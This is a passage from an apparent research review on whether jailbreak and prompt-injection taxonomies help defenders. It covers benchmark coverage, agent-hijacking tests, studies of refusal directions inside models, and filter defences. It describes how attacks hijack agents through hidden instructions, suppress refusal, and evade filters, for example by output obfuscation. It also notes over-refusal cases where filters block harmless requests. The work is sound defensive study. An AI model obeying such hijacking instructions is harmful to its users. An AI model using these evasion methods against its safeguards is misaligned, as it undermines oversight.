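| Late 2025 | 182 | 7.9 | 1.4 | 17.9% |
| Early 2026 | 259 | 6.8 | 1.4 | 20.4% |

The share of new attacks has risen since late 2024, so the list shows no sign of nearing completion. But the share is a weak measure of how much is left to discover, because researchers generally need something new to publish. The number of new attacks per paper has stayed between 1.2 and 1.6, and the share has risen partly because recent papers mention fewer old attacks. The language model also missed about a tenth of the attacks in an expert-checked sample, mainly lesser-known ones, which would make the true share somewhat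 higher.

Whether the list can be complete also depends on how broad its classes are. Iyer and colleagues placed about 94 per cent of their groups in a taxonomy of 507 types and dropped the rest as out of scope or not really attacks. The taxonomy was complete in that sense, but 60 of the types were catch-alls that each held ten or more different attacks, and one, for altered images, held 126. Vague entries make it easy to write a list that never needs another, but a defender who tests three of the 126 altered-image attacks and counts the type as covered has learned very little about the others.

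ATT&CK's curators have had an easier task because defenders can respond to many procedures in the same way. Nobody has yet shown that defenders can do this within most of the 507 types.

### One set of benchmarks, two coverage figures

Iyer and colleagues also checked what benchmarks test. They arranged the 507 types in a grid, with four rows for the attacker's goal and six columns for the layer of defence the attack bypasses. They then marked the cells that three widely used benchmarks cover. HarmBench tests whether models produce harmful answers, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether agents obey instructions hidden in outside data.

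| What the attacker wants | Direct instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images and audio | Hidden instructions in outside data | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 78, tested | 108, tested | 125, tested | 53, tested | 0 | 13 |
| Control of tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45, tested | 0 |
| Private information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0, tested | 13 |
| Disrupted service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

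The benchmarks test six of the 24 cells, or 25 per cent. HarmBench covers two of those six only lightly, and excluding those two lowers coverage to 17 per cent. Adding three more benchmarks brings in no new cells. But the six cells contain most of the types, so coverage measured by type is about 80 per cent.

Iyer and colleagues prefer the 25 per cent figure. They argue that counting types measures what researchers like to study, since cells that researchers neglect end up with few types. That is a fair objection to the 80 per cent figure, but the 25 per cent figure also depends on a choice, which is to give a cell with one type the same weight as a cell with 125. Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are "design choices, not natural kinds".

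Such counts depend heavily on how each type of attack is classified, as one cell in the grid shows. The table lists no type that steals private information through instructions hidden in outside data, although two of the benchmarks test such attacks and EchoLeak used one against Microsoft's Copilot. The types that fit were probably filed one row up, under control of tools, since an agent usually has to take some action to leak data. Two experts independently classified 115 attacks. They chose the same cell for 86 per cent of them (a kappa of 0.84) and the same type, out of 507, for 70 per cent. They disagreed most about attacks on private information, choosing different cells for 6 of 15.

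A benchmark can cover a cell and still miss much of it, as Damianakis and Psounis found when they looked for role play in benchmarks for agents. A US government test shows how much difference such a gap can make.

### From 11 to 81 per cent in one cell

In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used AgentDojo to test an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. In each scenario, the agent worked on an ordinary task for its user and came across hidden instructions to do something else. The best of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11 per cent of the time.

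CAISI then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model, and the success rate rose to 81 per cent. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that the testers developed the attacks on one set of user tasks and measured them on another, so the attacks could not succeed merely by fitting the tasks used to develop them. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other simulated settings, although the testers had written them for only one.

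The old and new attacks are in the same column of the grid, hidden instructions in outside data. A benchmark with either set would cover the same cells, so its coverage would be the same whether the figure was 11 or 81 per cent.

CAISI also looked at five malicious tasks separately. On average, the agent carried them out 57 per cent of the time on a single attempt and 80 per cent when the attacker had 25 attempts. If every attempt at every task had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always have worked, so some tasks must have succeeded nearly every time and others hardly ever. The tasks also differed greatly in harm, from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. An attack that rarely achieves the ransom task may matter more than one that always gets the email sent.

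The model is long out of date, and newer ones do far better. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, and that attackers in a broader Gray Swan test succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. But protection is still uneven. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested four families of automated jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks, including nearly all those that used a fixed disguise. Most of the successful attacks were ones that adjust to the model's replies. An average over the four families would make the models look safer than they are against the family that an informed attacker would choose.

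In a later public competition, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They hijacked every one at least once, though the number of successes varied sharply between models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the most robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. A benchmark of a few attacks that beat strong models might therefore be more informative than one of many attacks that beat weak models, even if the second covers more classes.

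### What an empty box is good for

People who defend coverage can accept all of this and reply that they use it to find out what nobody has tested, which is a much more modest and better use. An empty box means there is no evidence at all, even if a green one means little.

The bottom row of the grid, for example, covers attacks meant to disrupt a service, and it is empty for all six benchmarks that Iyer and colleagues examined. Researchers have published attacks that make a model use up to 46 times as many tokens while reasoning about a question, and others that cut a service to 1 per cent of its capacity with five requests a minute. In the first case, the model's answer remains correct. Every existing benchmark checks only the model's outputs and actions, so it would record no failure while the owner's bill multiplied. The gap is visible from the empty row, but adding more jailbreaks to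 HarmBench would never have revealed it. The row also shows that the missing benchmark would have to measure cost and delay.

CAISI's testers noticed that AgentDojo did not test whether an attacker could make an agent run a malicious program, send out a user's files in bulk, or email tailored phishing messages to the user's contacts. They added tasks for all three and frequently got the agent to carry them out.

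A list can even suggest attacks that nobody has published. Of the 507 types, 106 do not appear in any of the 932 papers. Iyer and colleagues added them from other security writing or by reasoning about what an attacker might do, such as hiding instructions in a calendar invitation. But a taxonomy can only show gaps in the categories it includes. ATT&CK had no category for AI orchestration, so a team that covered every ATT&CK technique would have seen no gap there on its heatmap.

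### Testing coverage against later attacks

None of these studies measured whether systems with higher coverage suffer less harm from attacks that people devise later. This is the question buyers care about, and researchers could answer it.

To test whether coverage makes systems safer, researchers would first fix a taxonomy and record the coverage of, say, thirty defended systems. A year later they would try attacks that first appeared during that year, giving attackers the same number of attempts on every system and weighting each success by the harm it would do. Coverage would have to predict these losses better than a simpler measure, the success rate of the old attacks. Without that comparison, high coverage might appear to work only because careful developers tend to both test more classes and build better defences. Gray Swan, which ran the hijacking competition, could supply some of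 the material, as it plans to update its benchmark every quarter through new competitions. For conventional networks, insurers may already have the data for such a test if they record customers' ATT&CK coverage alongside their claims.

An experiment could separate the effect of breadth from that of effort more cleanly. A developer could train one copy of a model on 1,000 attacks from two classes and another copy on 1,000 attacks from ten, then test both on the next year's attacks. If the second copy did better only on the eight extra classes, breadth would be useful, but only against the listed classes. If it also did better on attacks that fit none of the ten classes, a high coverage figure would be evidence of safety against new kinds of attack.

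## Do different attacks work through the same cause inside the model?

A developer who trains a model on ten classes of attack can expect it to resist an eleventh only if the eleventh works in a similar way. If role play, ciphers and rare languages all exploit the same flaw in the model, fixing that flaw should stop all three. If they work through different causes, a catalogue may be right to separate them, but only if its named techniques correspond to those causes.

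Researchers look for causes by recording what happens inside a model as it processes an attack. They need access to the model's parameters, so nearly all the evidence comes from open models, most of them small or old.

### Comparing a model's activations

A language model works in layers. At each layer it turns every token into a *vector*, a list of several thousand numbers. These numbers are the model's *activations*. Researchers record them at the same place, such as the last token of the prompt, for two sets of prompts. They then average each set and subtract:

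*direction = average activation on set A − average activation on set B*

If set A contains harmful requests and set B harmless ones, the direction shows how the model's activity typically changes when a request is harmful. To compare two directions *a* and *b*, researchers use cosine similarity:

*cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)*

Here *a · b* means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and |*a*| is the length of *a*. The cosine is 1 if the two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite.

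Suppose a model had only two numbers per token, and that they averaged (5, 3) on harmful requests and (1, 0) on harmless ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (4, 3), which has length √(16 + 9), or 5. If another comparison gives the direction (0, 5), the cosine between the two directions is (4 × 0 + 3 × 5) / (5 × 5), or 0.6. In a real model with 4,096 numbers per token, two random directions would almost always have a cosine within about 0.05 of zero, so 0.6 would be a large overlap.

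A direction could still be a by-product that doesn't influence the answer, so researchers also add it to the activations or remove it, and check whether the model's behavior changes, much as the OpenAI team did with the toxic persona feature.

### Evidence for one cause

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tried this on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they calculated the difference between its average internal activations on harmful and harmless instructions at many layers and token positions, and kept the one that most affected refusals. When they removed this *refusal direction*, the models refused far fewer of 100 harmful instructions. When they added it, the models refused harmless instructions too. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be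 dangerous. Removing the direction barely changed most scores for knowledge and reasoning, so the drop in refusals did not come from general damage to the models.

One direction can therefore control refusal, but this doesn't show that attackers' prompts work by suppressing it, since they may prevent refusal in another way. Arditi and colleagues examined only one attack, a meaningless string found by an algorithm, on the smallest of their models, which is now obsolete. Adding the string to harmful requests made the refusal direction about as weak as it was for harmless requests, while a random string of the same length left it strong. Some of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, also shifted their attention from the harmful request to the string.

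Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared many more attacks on four models. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and their developers have since replaced them. For each type of attack, they subtracted the model's average activation on plain requests from its average on the same requests with the attack applied. Every pair of the resulting *jailbreak vectors* had a positive cosine similarity, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6.

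They then reran successful attacks while subtracting a jailbreak vector from the model's activations. Whichever attack type the vector came from, the average success rate across all types fell from 100 per cent to below 14 per cent, and often to zero. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left it between 57 and 71 per cent. The vector for meaningless strings stopped every attack they tried it on, although those strings share no wording with a role play. The vectors also worked across the two failure modes that Wei and colleagues had proposed.

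The attacks clearly had something in common, but it may not have been the reason they worked. Each jailbreak vector comes from comparing a request with and without extra material, so it may partly represent that material. A vector from harmless additions would have been a stricter control than a random one. Ball and colleagues also left out ciphers, which seem the least likely to work the way role play does. They proposed that successful attacks work by making a request seem less harmful to the model. Effective attacks did weaken the harmfulness signal in most of the models, but the attacks that weakened it most were not reliably the most successful.

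*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) reports a similar result for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an old model that accepts images. A defence that used a jailbreak direction from one dataset worked almost equally well when the direction came from another, with success rates differing by at most 1.7 percentage points.

Attacks that succeed on one model often succeed on others, which might also suggest a common flaw. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tried 33 attack strategies on 20 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. To measure how similar two models were, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in each model, meaning the prompts with the closest activations. They then divided the number of neighbour pairs found in both models by the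 number found in either. If the models had 60 of the 100 neighbours in common for every prompt, their similarity would be 60 / 140, or 0.43.

Angell and colleagues found that the more similar two models were, the better an attack's strength on one predicted its success on the other. When they trained some models to imitate another model's answers to harmless prompts, the models became more similar and attacks transferred between them more often. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, not just gaps in safety training.

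When attacks transfer between two models, this suggests that the models share flaws, but it doesn't show whether different attacks exploit the same flaw. If both models have one flaw that lets role plays through and another that lets ciphers through, both attacks will transfer.

### Evidence for several causes

If all attacks had the same cause, a classifier that learned to recognise it in some attacks should recognise it in others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested this with *probes*, small classifiers that make predictions from a model's activations. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 attack methods, ran them on five open models, and trained probes to predict which would succeed.

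On familiar attack methods, the probes were right at least 70 per cent of the time, and more than 80 per cent for three of the models. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of the training in turn. On the method left out, mean accuracy was typically under 70 per cent and often below the guessing baseline. A probe that had learned nothing relevant should score about the same as guessing, so the probes that scored below it had apparently learned features that went with success in the familiar attacks and with failure in the new one. The exception was a Mistral model without safety training, on which probes transferred much better.

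Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features. However, a probe trained to predict whether an attack will succeed may rely on features that don't cause the success. On one Llama model, the median attack method worked 4 per cent of the time and the best one 40 per cent, so a probe could do well just by recognising the method. That would not help it with a new method, even if every attack worked through the same cause.

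More recent work shows that probes do learn such shortcuts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examined two probes for detecting harmful requests. The early-layer probe distinguished two collections of harmless text better than it distinguished harmful requests from benign ones, so it was largely detecting topics. The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests but none of 300 from an adaptive attack. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) found that training a probe to separate known attacks more widely could push its performance on new data towards chance. The problem remains in larger models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which concerns Google's commercial models, found no probe design that was best across all the kinds of new input.

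A probe that transfers between attacks doesn't necessarily show that they work through the same cause. *BASIS* (2026) reports that a probe on Qwen3-8B trained to detect one type of prompt injection also detected five others almost perfectly. But this probe predicts whether a text contains an injection, not whether the injection will work. All six types, by definition, insert an instruction into text the model is supposed to treat as data, so they share that feature whether or not they succeed for the same reason.

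Changing a model's activations gives stronger evidence than reading them. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner et al., 2025) searched for directions that control refusal when added or removed. In every model tested, it found sets of up to five such directions at right angles to one another, and mixtures of these directions also controlled refusal.

Directions at right angles may still depend on each other, because later layers can combine them. In one test, removing either of two such directions weakened the other in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore required that removing one direction leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions came close enough to meeting this condition to count as independent. In Gemma 2 2B, removing each additional one weakened refusal further, and removing four weakened it more than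 removing the direction found by Arditi and colleagues' method.

So more than one direction inside these models controls refusal. For technique classes to match these directions, role plays would have to act on one and ciphers on another, and nobody has shown that. In the closest result, an algorithm produced meaningless strings that suppressed one of the independent directions, and these strings worked 36 per cent of the time. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and the largest with published results in this study are small by current standards.

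### The same number, read two ways

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, from declining to help with a crime to declining to answer a question that is too vague. The cosines between the refusal directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and the researchers called them distinct. Ball and colleagues had found the same range for jailbreak vectors but treated it as a sign of similarity.

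Both descriptions can be right. Suppose each of two directions is the sum of a shared part and a part of its own, with all the parts equally long and at right angles to each other. The cosine between the two directions is then 0.5. We would expect a cosine in this range if the causes were partly shared, so we can't use it to decide between one cause and several.

Joad and colleagues also found that adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly changed how the model phrased its refusal. When they broke the activations down into smaller features, they found a core set that many kinds of refusal shared and other features specific to one kind. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about refusing for safety and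 refusing for lack of knowledge.

### Separate entries and a common late step

Attacks might interfere with a model in different ways but all disrupt the same late step, where detecting harm leads to refusal. Probes trained on one kind of attack would then fail on another, as Kirch and colleagues found, and pushing the late step back towards refusal would stop every attack, as Ball and colleagues found. In the simplest version of this account, attacks should have different effects in early layers and similar effects in late ones.

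He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakLens*, found nearly the opposite. They trained probes to separate harmful prompts from safe ones at each layer of five models with up to 13 billion parameters, then applied them to seven kinds of jailbreak. In roughly the first ten layers, the probes classified most of the attacks as safe. In roughly the last ten, the classifications varied by attack. In those layers of Llama 2 7B, nested fictions and requests disguised as code were still classified as safe, while requests reworded by another language model were classified as harmful even though they succeeded.

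The agreement in early layers may mean little, because the probes became highly accurate only around the tenth layer. An earlier probe can classify an attack as safe because it cannot yet detect harm. Probe error is a less likely explanation for the differences in later layers.

He et al. also identified one attention head that promotes refusal and another that promotes compliance. The table shows their activity in Llama 2 7B, scaled so that the refusal head scores 1 for plain harmful requests and the compliance head scores 1 for safe ones.

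| Prompt | Compliance head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Safe request | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Meaningless string | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Rewording by another model | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Nested fiction | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Request inside another task | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Request disguised as code | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Human template altered by an algorithm | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Prompt evolved by an algorithm | 0.02 | 0.76 |

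He et al. write that every attack suppresses refusal and enhances compliance, but their figures vary by attack. Meaningless strings and reworded requests did not affect the refusal head, and the two attacks at the bottom of the table barely affected the compliance head. The pattern also depends on the model, since the altered templates reduced the refusal head to 0.28 in this model but only to 0.87 in Llama 3 8B. In these old models, at least, the attacks did not all act on the same component.

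Newer studies measure separately whether a model registers harm and whether it is about to refuse. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, did this for three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and found three patterns in the activations just before the answer:

- A persona left the harm signal intact but suppressed the refusal signal.
- Rewording suppressed the harm signal, while the refusal signal stayed active.
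- Disguising the request as code suppressed both.

These look like three separate entry points, and they match three familiar techniques, but one example of each cannot show that all personas, for instance, work alike. The rewording attack is also hard to explain with a single switch, because it succeeded with the refusal signal on.

The harm signal returned once the models began to comply and write their answers. The persona and rewording attacks converged only at this point, when both looked much like ordinary harmful answers. The code attack remained distinct, with weaker signals.

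### Two causes in one role play

The best evidence for a late step comes from role play. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) tested four role plays on four models, the newest of which was Qwen3-14B. The models refused between 41 and 99 per cent of harmful requests without role play, and at most about 10 per cent with it.

Chowdhury and colleagues measured the difference inside the models between harmful and harmless requests at two places, the request itself and the tokens that introduce the answer. In three of the models, when a role play had defeated a refusal, the difference kept 75 to 80 per cent of its usual strength at the request but only 9 to 14 per cent at the tokens that introduce the answer. When the model still refused, the difference kept 26 to 30 per cent at those tokens. When the role play worked, the models still represented the request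 as harmful, but this had less influence on the answer.

Restoring the usual difference at the start of the answer brought refusals back without any change to the prompt, in some settings every time. This is direct evidence that the model's state at that point matters. However, the researchers designed and tested this repair on the same requests. In later experiments with separate test requests, undoing the effect of the fictional scenario also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 34 percentage points in Llama and 87 in Gemma, which makes the repair weak evidence about the cause.

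The study also suggests that "role play" is too broad a class. In Llama 3.1 8B, the fictional scenario acted largely through three attention heads in layer 15. Resetting those heads to the activity they had without the scenario reduced harmful compliance by 56 percentage points. The instructions about the task and the form of the answer had their largest effect through a different component, in layer 10. Resetting that component to the activity it had without the instructions reduced harmful compliance by 33 percentage points. A catalogue with one entry for role play would group the scenario and the instructions together, while PIAtlas would distinguish them because it labels parts of a text separately.

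Chowdhury and colleagues could not establish that the two routes meet at a later step, because their tests of later components gave no clearer results than tests of comparable control components. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) finds a direction in the late layers of three small models that controls whether an answer begins with a refusal, but it doesn't show that different attacks all act on that direction.

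For now, the most plausible reading is that different attacks begin to affect the model in different ways but partly share a late step. This reading applies only to open models far weaker than the best current ones.

### An experiment that would settle it

Chua and colleagues have come closest to a decisive test by training models so that the harm and refusal signals rise together, both before and during the answer. The average success rate of four attacks fell by a factor of about 4.7 in each of their two main models. Several attacks may therefore exploit the same weak link between registering harm and refusing. But the training also included examples of refusals, which could explain part of the improvement. The method also responds to harm wherever the model registers it, so it could stop attacks even if they work in quite different ways.

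Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, blocked 78 per cent of jailbreak attempts by skipping the layers where jailbreaks were easiest to recognise. They used a model with its safety training already removed, so the result is weak evidence about how attacks defeat refusal. They also warn that a layer where attacks are easy to recognise need not be where the failure begins.

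A better experiment would interfere with one entry and leave the late step alone. Researchers could use a few role plays to find the component through which a fictional scenario acts, then reset that component and try attacks that had played no part in finding it. Each view makes a different prediction:

| If this is true | Other role plays | Ciphers and rare languages |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks share the cause | Fail | Fail |
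| Causes match technique names | Fail | Still succeed |
| Causes cut across technique names | Some fail | Some fail |

The model would have to keep answering harmless requests, including harmless role plays, and resetting random components of the same size would need to have much less effect. Researchers should then repeat the experiment starting from ciphers. They would need a current large model, so they would probably have to work with its developer.

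The last row of the table fits almost any mixed result, so before resetting the component, researchers would have to predict which attacks will fail. They could base these predictions on measurements of how strongly each new attack affects the component. If these predictions were more accurate than ones based on the technique names, the internal cause would be the better way to divide the attacks.

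## Do defences against known attacks work on new ones?

Few researchers can reset components inside a current large model, but anyone who runs a filter can do a cruder test of whether one defence works against a whole class of attacks. They can train the filter on a few ciphers and see whether it stops others. If it doesn't, the developer has to collect cipher attacks one by one, and the category is useful only for organising them.

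The result depends on what counts as new:

- *A new version* belongs to a class that the defence has trained on, such as an untried cipher.
- *A new class* works in a way that none of the training attacks did.
- *An adaptive attack* is designed to beat this particular defence.

If a defence trained on known attacks in a class also stops new versions of them, that is evidence that the class is useful. If training on cipher attacks also stopped role-play attacks, users would be safer, but the distinction between the two classes would matter less for fixing the model. Adaptive attacks test the defence more than the class, because the attacker can look for anything the defence misses, in that class or any other.

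### One example per strategy

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) asked how much a defender can learn from a single successful attack. They chose six attack strategies, including ciphers, gradual escalation over a conversation, and prompts padded with examples of an assistant complying. For each strategy, a language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of one successful attack, aimed at a range of harmful requests. The researchers used these to train a filter that screened requests to three models, including GPT-4o.

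The best of their five methods cut the success rate of the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, and that of new variants by a factor of more than 15. The variants changed part of the strategy, for instance by switching to a different cipher. Across both sets, about 12 per cent of attacks succeeded without the imitations and about 1.3 per cent with them. One example therefore helped the filter considerably against the rest of the class, but less against attacks that differed more from the example.

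How well protection extended to the variants also depended on the defence. Filters that matched character patterns worked well on the original strategies but lost more of their effect on the variants than the best method did. One defence can work across a whole class of attacks while another works on only part of it, so a result from one filter is not enough to establish that the class is real.

The models and the filter are now obsolete. A more lasting limitation is that Peng and colleagues tested the filter only on strategies for which it already had an example, so the 15-fold reduction applies to new versions of known strategies, not to new classes of attack.

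In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) disguised 100 harmful requests in three ways that Llama Guard, a widely used filter, had not seen in training. Llama Guard blocked 72 per cent of the plain requests, 50 per cent of those in a template, 20 per cent of those hidden in code and 12 per cent of those in Base64. The researchers then updated a small filter of their own with one attack at a time. It typically reached its best performance on a type of attack after two examples, but took longer with Base64 and Zulu.

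### Six threats in a live product

Sangfor, a Chinese security company, now uses a similar method in its product. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that watches live traffic for attacks that get past the company's filter. When staff confirm a new threat, they supply at least 30 examples of it. Language models then write about 4,000 training samples, half of them harmless, and the system retrains the filter. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when staff did the work by hand.

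The results for six threats allow a comparison that Peng and colleagues could not make, because the filter was tested on each threat before being trained on it. The scores below are F1 scores, which reach 100 only if a filter catches every harmful request and blocks no harmless ones.

| Threat, in order of training | Original filter | After training on earlier threats only | After training on this threat |
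|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 73 | – | 97 |
| Misinformation about territory | 22 | 25 | 99 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61 | 70 | 99 |
| Help with gambling | 52 | 60 | 99 |
| Role play | 84 | 87 | 98 |
| Disguise in mathematical symbols | 58 | 69 | 97 |

Training on other threats raised the score on a given threat by 3 to 11 points, and training on that threat then raised it by another 11 to 74. The last column is high partly because the system releases a new version only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat. But on published attacks that used the same three disguises and were left out of training, scores also rose, from 75 to 94 for classical Chinese, from 89 to 98 for role play and from 77 to 92 for mathematical symbols.

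This is good evidence for sorting attacks by technique, at least for someone who maintains a filter. For each of the three disguises, the same remedy worked across attacks that used it, and remedies for other threats helped much less. The misinformation results are a reason to be wary of broader classes. After training on misinformation about territory, the filter's score for misinformation about physical harm went from 71 to 70.

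Over two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a rare language, which got past it twice because the models that write the training samples are weak in such languages. So even a class of similar attacks can lack a defence just because the developer has no good examples to train on.

Other recent systems also update themselves. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) collects jailbreaks and articles about them from the web, and detected 93.9 per cent of attacks across ten strategies. *DARWIN* (2026) trains a filter against an automated attacker that keeps improving, and caught an average of 95.0 per cent of harmful inputs over nine benchmarks. An average over established attacks, however high, cannot show how well a filter would work on a class of attack that is new to it.

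### Learning the disguise instead of the harm

Sangfor's original filter caught 97 per cent of harmful role plays, but it also blocked 67 per cent of harmless ones. After training, it caught about the same share of harmful role plays and blocked under 2 per cent of harmless ones, so it mainly learned that a role play is not harmful in itself.

Many experiments would miss this problem. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, only harmful requests were disguised, so a filter that blocked everything in Base64 would have scored perfectly on Base64 attacks even if it could not tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

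*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 filters and detectors from 17 developers on jailbreaks and on harmless requests disguised in the same ways. Some were dedicated detectors, and others were general models, such as GPT-5.4, asked to judge whether a request was harmful. On harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, the median false-alarm rate was 50.4 per cent for the dedicated detectors and 14.2 per cent for the general models. One detector, Lakera Guard, caught 95.3 per cent of jailbreaks but blocked 81.9 per cent of the harmless requests.

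Of 13 jailbreak techniques, the hardest to catch was ASCII art, in which keyboard characters form pictures of letters. The median system caught 11.6 per cent of these attacks. Only two systems caught at least half, and they also blocked most of the harmless ASCII art. Newer or larger general models didn't usually catch more jailbreaks than older or smaller ones from the same family, but most of them raised fewer false alarms.

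Dedicated detectors did much better on prompt injection. PIGuard caught 92.1 per cent of injections with false alarms on only 0.3 per cent of harmless texts, while no general model caught more than 69.2 per cent. A plausible reason is that a detector can recognise a prompt injection by its form, since the attacker puts an instruction where it does not belong, whereas a prompt in the form of a jailbreak may carry a harmless request. The comparison is not quite fair, because Waibl and colleagues told the general models to look for harm, not for injected instructions. The two injection datasets also date from 2023 and 2024, so the dedicated detectors may have trained on similar texts.

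If a filter reacts to the disguise around a harmful request, the attacks in any class with a recognisable disguise will appear to share a remedy. An experiment on shared remedies therefore needs to include harmless requests in the same disguise, to check whether the filter blocks those too.

### Giving a detector the list

Instead of training a detector on examples, a developer can describe the classes of attack in its prompt. *Guarding the Guardrails* tested this with GPT-5 on 91 conversations, mostly in Italian, in which students had successfully attacked a small model. With the taxonomy in its prompt, GPT-5 caught 13 attacks that it had missed without the taxonomy, but missed two that it had caught before. It missed another 18 either way.

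A split of 13 to 2 is unlikely to be chance, but the taxonomy may not have helped by dividing attacks well. Its long list of tricks may have made GPT-5 more likely to flag any conversation, and the test could not detect false alarms because all 91 conversations were attacks. In a separate task, GPT-5 had to name the techniques in each conversation. On average it found 22 per cent of the correct families without the taxonomy and 26 per cent with it. GPT-5 seems to have become better at detecting attacks without becoming much better at classifying them.

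The researchers had refined their classes using conversations from the same contest, so the attacks were not new to the taxonomy either. A better test would use later attacks mixed with harmless conversations. It would also give some copies of GPT-5 the same techniques shuffled into arbitrary families. If the shuffled list worked as well as the original, the benefit would come from the examples rather than their grouping.

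### Training on the parts of an attack

Attackers often reuse and combine a few moves, so training a filter on those moves might work better than training it on whole attacks. Sangfor's system does something like this. A language model reduces examples of a new disguise to a set of rewriting rules, covering features such as vocabulary and sentence structure. The system then applies combinations of these rules to ordinary requests on ten subjects. Because it rewrites harmless requests as well as harmful ones, the filter should be less likely to block a request just because it is disguised.

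Waibl and colleagues used components for testing instead. One of their datasets draws on a library of 148 components, 73 that change how an attacker frames a request and 75 that change how the attacker expresses it. They applied these singly, in pairs and in larger groups, in 843 configurations. A researcher could train a filter on single components from such a library and then test it on unseen combinations. If the filter failed on combinations whose parts it could handle separately, knowing which components it handles would not be enough to predict which attacks it can stop.

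A harder test is to leave some components out of training. At Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Constitutional Classifiers* with 5,681 attacks built from components that they had not used to vary the training data. Some were entirely new jailbreaks, and others were attempts to beat this kind of defence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 95 per cent of the attacks with the defence and 14 per cent without it. The defence protected much better against unfamiliar methods than Sangfor's filter did before each round of training, although the two tests used different attacks and measures. Unlike most of the others, Anthropic's defence relies mainly on what a request or answer contains, and much less on how the attacker worded the request.

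### Judging the content

Anthropic began with a "constitution", a set of rules that separates harmful content from harmless content on the same subject. For example, the rules allow explaining household chemicals but not helping someone obtain restricted ones. Anthropic then used language models to write training data from these rules for two classifiers. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway through.

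An early version faced 183 active testers, who spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic was looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a strategy that works on the great majority of questions in a subject. No submission got answers to all ten questions that were even half as detailed as an unguarded model's. But this version also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. The later version, which blocked 95 per cent of the unfamiliar attacks, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points.

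We might expect this approach to generalise for a similar reason to watching an agent's tools. However the attacker words the request, the answer is useless unless it contains the dangerous information. *Steering Beyond the Support* also tries to avoid depending on a list of attacks, by simulating the internal activity of a jailbroken model and training against that.

The most successful testers mostly didn't use familiar ways of disguising harmful requests. They rephrased questions until they sounded harmless, or got very long answers that included some of the details the graders were looking for. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. Part of the difficulty was now deciding what counts as harmful rather than recognising disguises, and this is also a classification problem.

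### When attackers study the defence

Peng and colleagues noted in 2024 that attackers had publicly broken even leading defences within hours of release. Anthropic's classifiers have lasted longer, but further testing found gaps in them too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two classes of attack that got past the earlier design. *Reconstruction attacks* scatter a harmful request through harmless material. *Output obfuscation* makes the model disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that nobody could understand it without seeing the request.

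These attacks also make the model's answers less accurate. Of two attacks that combined both methods, one reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74 per cent to 32 per cent, and the other reduced it to 49 per cent. But this difference suggests that attackers could find versions that do less damage.

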